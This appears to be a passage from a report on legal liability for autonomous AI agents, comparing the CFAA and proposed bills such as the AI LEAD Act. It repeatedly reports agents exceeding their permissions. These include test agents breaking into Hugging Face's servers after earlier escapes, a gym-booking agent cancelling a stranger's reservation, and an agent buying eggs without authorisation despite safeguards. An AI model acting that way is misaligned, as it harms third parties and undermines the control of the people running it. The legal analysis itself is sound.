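The CFAA also lets victims sue for damages, but only if somebody violated it, so the same intent requirement applies. It expressly excludes claims over negligent software design. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm has suggested giving people a right to sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack.

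### Could nobody be liable?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for, it may be that "no one could be liable under current law" (Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc).

Others think existing law covers much of this conduct. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports Ohm's argument that the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices and the states' tort laws could hold companies accountable in civil court. He also praised the common law as flexible enough for new situations. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several lawsuits against AI companies, told Axios that consumer-protection and product-liability law can address much of the problem while governments debate new rules. His firm benefits if courts agree, but California's suit relies on a similar idea.

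Weil's warning is most convincing for hacking offences, because some other crimes require no intention to cause harm. Arizona prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez with negligent homicide although she never meant to hit anyone. If an agent disabled a hospital's computers and a patient died, prosecutors in many states could consider a similar charge against whoever ran it with gross carelessness. If the agent only copied data or cost a company money, they would have much less basis for charging that person.

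Negligence law partly solves the problem of compensation, because a claimant can prove that OpenAI tested its agents carelessly without proving that anyone wanted a break-in. Trespass to chattels, which means interference with someone else's movable property, is the tort that best describes a break-in, but it generally requires an intentional act. Negligence does not, but the economic loss rule may defeat a negligence claim if Hugging Face lost only money. The company's best answer would be that the agents damaged its servers or data. A consumer whose private records leaked might find it even harder to prove a loss that courts will compensate.

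So a victim could have evidence that a company was careless and still recover little. If every person involved took reasonable care, Weil's warning would apply to ordinary negligence claims too.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the CFAA through their AI Agent Accountability Act, which would create civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents, with separate tests for operators and developers. Hawley told the hearing that agents are "a product" and that companies that make them recklessly should be responsible if somebody suffers serious harm.

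*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language report, describes the tests in most detail. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it failed to provide reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Roll Call reports Hawley's simpler version, in which companies are responsible for "reckless design" and users for "reckless deployment".

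The two descriptions differ in ways that would matter in court. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a developer could be guilty without having been reckless. An operator would be much harder to convict if the prosecutor had to prove that they *knew* what the agent would do, rather than that they were reckless in deploying it. Under either description, the prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended the particular break-in.

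| Rule | What a prosecutor would have to prove | OpenAI's July test |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA today | A person intended the access and knew the facts that made it unauthorised | Probably not met |
| Bill, operator test | The operator knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage | Met only if staff saw the earlier escapes and understood what might follow |
| Bill, developer test | The developer knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Knowledge is easy to prove; the dispute would be about safeguards |

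A company that both makes and runs an agent could be prosecuted under either test, and prosecutors would naturally choose the one for developers. But they could not use it against OpenAI for the July attack, because the US Constitution forbids punishing an act under a criminal law passed after it.

The bill would let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit CFAA offences. Murphy said that executives could go to prison if their products cause damage. Under the current CFAA, maximum sentences for a first offence range from one year for simple unauthorised access to ten years for intentionally causing serious damage, with longer terms if somebody is badly hurt. Judges might be uneasy about giving the longest of these sentences to a developer who was only careless. Bailey objected that hacking laws are supposed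 to be neutral between technologies, and he doubted that amending the CFAA would necessarily help.

Hawley and Murphy announced the bill on 1 October 2026, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, described it as introduced, but LaCasse wrote a day later that the senators had announced plans to introduce it. Congress had not passed it by early December. Hawley's position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. Fellow Republicans at the hearing mostly stressed competition with China.

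### The gym user under the bill

Suppose again that Andrew Bird's gym was in California, and that the bill had been law in August 2026. A prosecutor would first have to show that cancelling the other customer's reservation was hacking. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v United States* (2021) that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The gym's software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so Bird could argue that nothing was off limits to his login. The prosecutor would answer that everybody understands a stranger's reservation to be off limits, whatever the software allows.

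Bird would probably not be liable as an operator. When he asked about the waiting list, he knew that his agent could get round the gym's booking limit, but not that it would answer his question by cancelling someone's place. If reckless deployment were enough, the case against him would be stronger, because he is head of AI at a technology company and had just seen a warning sign. But recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and the risk here was only that someone would lose their place in a queue.

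Liability would be harder to avoid under the developer test. By August, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their own models, so a developer could hardly deny knowing that agents can hack. A court would have to decide whether "developer" meant the makers of OpenClaw, Anthropic or both. It would then consider whether reasonable safeguards would have included a pause before the agent altered another person's booking. OpenClaw's makers could add that pause more easily, but Anthropic could train its models to ask first.

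The bill could therefore expose the companies behind an agent to more liability than the person who gave it the task, whereas a vendor that blames "user error" places the responsibility on that person. A civil claim under the present CFAA usually requires losses of at least $5,000, which would rule out a claim over a lost place in a gym class. Without a similar minimum for its new offences, the bill could make it a crime to leave out an approval step when the omission causes a loss that small.

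## Which new liability rules have been proposed, and how would they divide the loss?

The AI Agent Accountability Act covers only hacking, but agents also delete data and waste money without hacking. Several other proposals would change who pays for those losses. An American victim usually has to prove that somebody was careless or that a product was defective. The proposals differ on whether to keep that requirement and on whether the operator, the developer or an insurer should pay first.

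### The options as their supporters see them

Supporters of negligence law think courts can raise the standard of care as people learn what works. Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence claims can push AI companies to strengthen their testing and controls, much as they have in computer security. A careful company also knows it will not have to pay for accidents it could not reasonably have prevented.

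Others would hold operators liable first, because operators choose the task, set the permissions, profit from the work and are usually easy to identify. Some bills would shift liability toward operators by protecting developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would require developers to publish information about their models and give them what VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) calls a conditional liability shield. The shield covers errors that arise when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, uses AI at work. The bill's text on congress.wiki excludes fraud and knowing misrepresentation, but otherwise an injured patient would generally have to sue the doctor. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield developers of the most capable models if they publish safety protocols.

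The case for strict developer liability rests on developers' control over their models and on the difficulty of proof. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove carelessness or a defect when the relevant decisions are "locked inside a few frontier AI developers' labs". The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, adds that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that can't test or fix the model. A developer can also spread the cost among its subscribers. An extra dollar a month from 10 million subscribers would raise $120 million a year, enough to cover 240 losses of $500,000.

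Interface would make liability depend on the agent's autonomy, which it divides into five levels. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and the user remains largely liable. Responsibility begins to shift to developers at levels 3 and 4. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and developers bear most of the responsibility. Interface would consider strict liability for level 5, and for level 4 if built-in checks did not reduce the risk enough. A developer could reduce its potential liability by requiring approval for payments. But a user could increase it again by turning off that requirement, unless the law classified the agent by how the developer had supplied it.

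Interface also suggests that insurers pay victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, as Britain's vehicle Acts provide. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers going further with a no-fault scheme, which would compensate victims without asking who was to blame. Such a scheme would suit losses too small to be worth litigating. Haykel describes a Washington Post reporter whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on eggs without his permission, despite safeguards meant to prevent this.

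### Prevention, use and the ability to pay

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident losses should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly recommended to Congress that costs fall on "those responsible and most able to prevent harm".

Which party can prevent a loss at the lowest cost depends on the precaution. If 1,000 operators each spend $2,000 to restrict a credential, they spend $2 million in total. A vendor that could make restricted credentials the default for $200,000 would prevent the same losses for a tenth of the cost. But if only the operators know which data matters, the vendor's default may block useful work or miss the danger. Anat Lior told Axios that leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share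 when their choices contribute to the harm.

Liability rules also affect how much people use agents. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence law gives people a reason to take care, but no reason to consider the harm that careful conduct still causes. In the earlier example, a 5,000-action run with a restricted credential still had an expected loss of $24,400. Suppose that loss would fall on strangers and the run is worth $10,000 to the operator. Under negligence, the operator pays $2,000 for the credential, owes the strangers nothing and gains $8,000, although the run does $16,400 more harm than good overall. Under strict liability, the operator would cancel the run. A run worth $50,000 would go ahead under either rule.

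Making the developer strictly liable influences operators less directly, because the developer would add its expected costs to its price. If half its customers restricted their credentials and half did not, a uniform surcharge would be roughly $110,000 a run. Careful customers would then subsidize careless ones, whose runs have an expected loss of $196,700 each. To avoid this, the developer would have to charge according to permissions or refuse to run agents with risky settings. Strict liability can also discourage useful work, because the developer would pay for all the harm its agents cause but receive only part of the benefit. If an agent helps to find a new drug, for example, much of the benefit goes to patients.

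These incentives weaken when the liable company cannot pay. A start-up with $5 million might face a 1 per cent chance of causing a $500 million loss. The expected harm is $5 million, but the start-up can lose only what it owns, so its expected cost is $50,000. It would have no financial reason to spend $100,000 on a safeguard that removed the whole risk. An insurer covering the full loss would charge at least $5 million without the safeguard and would give a large discount for it. Compulsory insurance could therefore make the start-up careful, if an insurer would sell it a policy.

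### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the most detailed of the federal bills, the *AI LEAD Act*, in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and make their developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about what the product does. A developer would also be strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if the user misused it in a foreseeable way.

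Several of the bill's definitions favour victims. "Developer" covers anyone who designs, codes or substantially modifies an AI system, so it would include a tool vendor such as Anysphere as well as Anthropic. A product's design includes any "unexpected skills or behaviors" the product develops. Harm includes financial injury, so the economic loss rule should not block claims under the bill. The strict liability claim may help victims less than these definitions suggest, because claimants who allege a defective design normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, and it is unclear whether the bill requires this for the strict claim too.

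The bill calls operators "deployers" and includes people who use AI for their own purposes. They are liable as developers only if they substantially modify the product or intentionally misuse it. A use that the developer intended cannot be misuse, and if the developer has specified no use, courts would infer the intended use from its target market and how it distributed the product. A vendor that sold an agent for unattended work would therefore have difficulty calling an unattended run misuse. Leaving a powerful token in a file the agent can read would not make the operator liable under the bill, though the operator could still face a negligence claim under state law.

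If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim can hold the operator liable in the developer's place, even if the operator did nothing wrong. The operator can then seek reimbursement. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must release an operator who did nothing wrong from the case on request.

The Act would also override many of the vendors' standard terms. Developers could not use contracts or terms and conditions to waive customers' rights or "unreasonably" limit liability for these harms. A court might well strike down a $100 cap on a consumer's claim, but could accept a higher cap that a large company had negotiated. PocketOS might not benefit, because although the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", its section on lawsuits lets only individuals, classes of individuals and government lawyers sue. The bill also has no rule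 that reduces damages for a claimant's own carelessness, so judges would have to decide whether to apply one.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager* says that the bill does not tell companies how to develop AI, and lists the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, among its supporters. Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* says that the bill would apply to harm that occurred before it became law.

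### The CLAIM Act and SAFE AI Act drafts

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released her draft CLAIM Act in October 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The strangers harmed by the 49 careful operators in the earlier example would then have someone to sue, but how much that helped them would depend on whether they still had to prove a defect.

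The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The Act covers much more than liability. The earlier outline, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), included safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties.

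Under this clause, unlike under hacking law, a lack of intention would help make the developer liable. Congress would have to settle whose intention counts, because when a user orders an agent to break into a server, the user intends the break-in but the developer does not. The clause would not help an operator suing over its own deleted database, because the operator is not a third party.

Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest current AI safety bill, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Neither draft is law, and any bill this Congress has not passed will lapse on 3 January 2027.

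### Model bills for the states

The Future of Life Institute has written two model bills that state legislatures could adopt. One, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make companies that train the largest models strictly liable, without proof of carelessness or a defect. It applies only if a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion of property damage in a year. Because the bill applies to training as well as release, it might cover harm from a test that went wrong before anyone sold the model. Many small accidents could also meet the threshold. Just over 20,000 deletions costing $50,000 each would pass $1 billion, if a court decided that deleted data counts as property. The bill exempts operators and users, but only from liability under the bill itself.

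The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would require a defect for liability, whether or not the harm was catastrophic. It would treat a frontier model as a product even if the developer supplies it as a service. Developers, distributors and operators would be jointly liable if their own conduct was a sufficiently direct cause of the harm.

This bill deals with supervision more directly than the others. A court would consider whether a person could realistically have understood the model's actions and stopped them in time. A control that is "impractical to exercise under realistic operational conditions" would not by itself protect the developer from liability. Approval prompts might well count as impractical, since few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. Developers would have to keep logs and test results for six years, and a court could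 assume that any missing records were unfavorable to the developer. But the bill leaves the rest of state product law in place, so the economic loss rule would probably still defeat many claims over lost data or money.

### Lawsuits instead of new rules

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported the White House's preference for lawsuits, telling Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules, and that President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

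Bessent's principle goes further than existing law and, taken literally, would require something like Trahan's draft. Eastland reports that there are few precedents on who must pay for a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told her that the law also hasn't settled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do. Lawsuits could answer these questions, but slowly. The *Benavides* jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, and the appeal is still pending.

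The White House no longer relies on lawsuits alone. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Republicans in Congress are divided. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) describes a discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm.

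### Objections and replies

Strict liability could be hardest on small developers and on those who publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that gives a model away earns nothing from each copy and can't switch off a dangerous one. The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill would still make the developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. Interface reports that some scholars expect stricter liability to deter smaller firms, but finds the evidence limited.

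The institute replies that its bill covers only companies that have trained models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and exempts universities and start-ups that just build on those models. This largely answers the objection to that bill, but not to the AI LEAD Act, which has no minimum size. That act could also burden small operators. An American shop that ran an agent on a foreign open-weight model might have to pay for the model's defects if American courts could not reach the developer.

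Another objection is that developer liability protects careless operators. Interface warns that people may deploy very autonomous agents recklessly if they expect to be "off the hook". Operators would remain liable for negligence under other laws, but a victim with a simple claim against a wealthy developer has little reason to sue the operator as well. Careless operators would therefore face a real threat of liability only if the developer could recover part of the money from them. The institute's strict-liability bill provides for contributions only between developers, and the AI LEAD Act lets an operator seek reimbursement from a developer but not the reverse. Unless other law filled the gap, a careless operator might pay nothing under either bill.

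Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. American courts mostly reserve strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and they often consider how common and how valuable the activity is. An agent that writes code or books gym classes is a poor candidate. A legislature can impose strict liability by statute, but the institute's strict-liability bill does so only for catastrophes. Covering ordinary accidents would require a broader law.

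### The fitness class under each rule

Andrew Bird's agent removed a gym customer from the waiting list for a class. Suppose that customer missed the class, paid $30 for another one, and could prove that the agent caused the loss. Suppose also that each rule applied in the gym's jurisdiction.

| Rule | Who pays the customer | Does Bird's error reduce anyone's share? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone who was careless, if the economic loss rule does not bar the claim | Yes, it can reduce the share of any careless company |
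| Operator answers first | Bird, who can then pursue the companies | It reduces what he can recover from them |
| Strict developer liability | Anthropic, OpenClaw's makers or both | Only if they can claim a contribution from him |
| Liability by autonomy | Mainly the companies, if the agent was at level 4 or 5 | Yes, if he was careless to let it continue |
| Compulsory insurance | Bird's insurer, which can then pursue the companies | It may reduce what the insurer recovers from them |
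| AI LEAD Act | A developer whose product was defective or carelessly designed; Bird if no such developer can pay | Probably not, because he did not intentionally misuse the agent |
| CLAIM Act draft | The developer, even if it was careful | Probably not |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The developer, because nobody intended the removal | Probably not |
| Model bill on catastrophic harm | Nobody, because the loss is far too small | No |
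| Model bill on product liability | Anthropic if Claude was defective, and possibly Bird, if the economic loss rule does not bar the claim | Not what the customer can collect, but it affects how the defendants divide the bill |

Bird's error never reduces the customer's own claim, though under separate shares the customer would have to collect Bird's part from Bird.

OpenClaw is free, open-source software, so its makers, unlike Anthropic, have no subscribers over whom to spread the $30.

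In most rows of the table, proving the claim would cost far more than $30. The AI LEAD Act would let a court award the customer reasonable legal fees, which might persuade a lawyer to take the case. An insurer that had to pay first could settle the claim without anyone proving whose fault it was.
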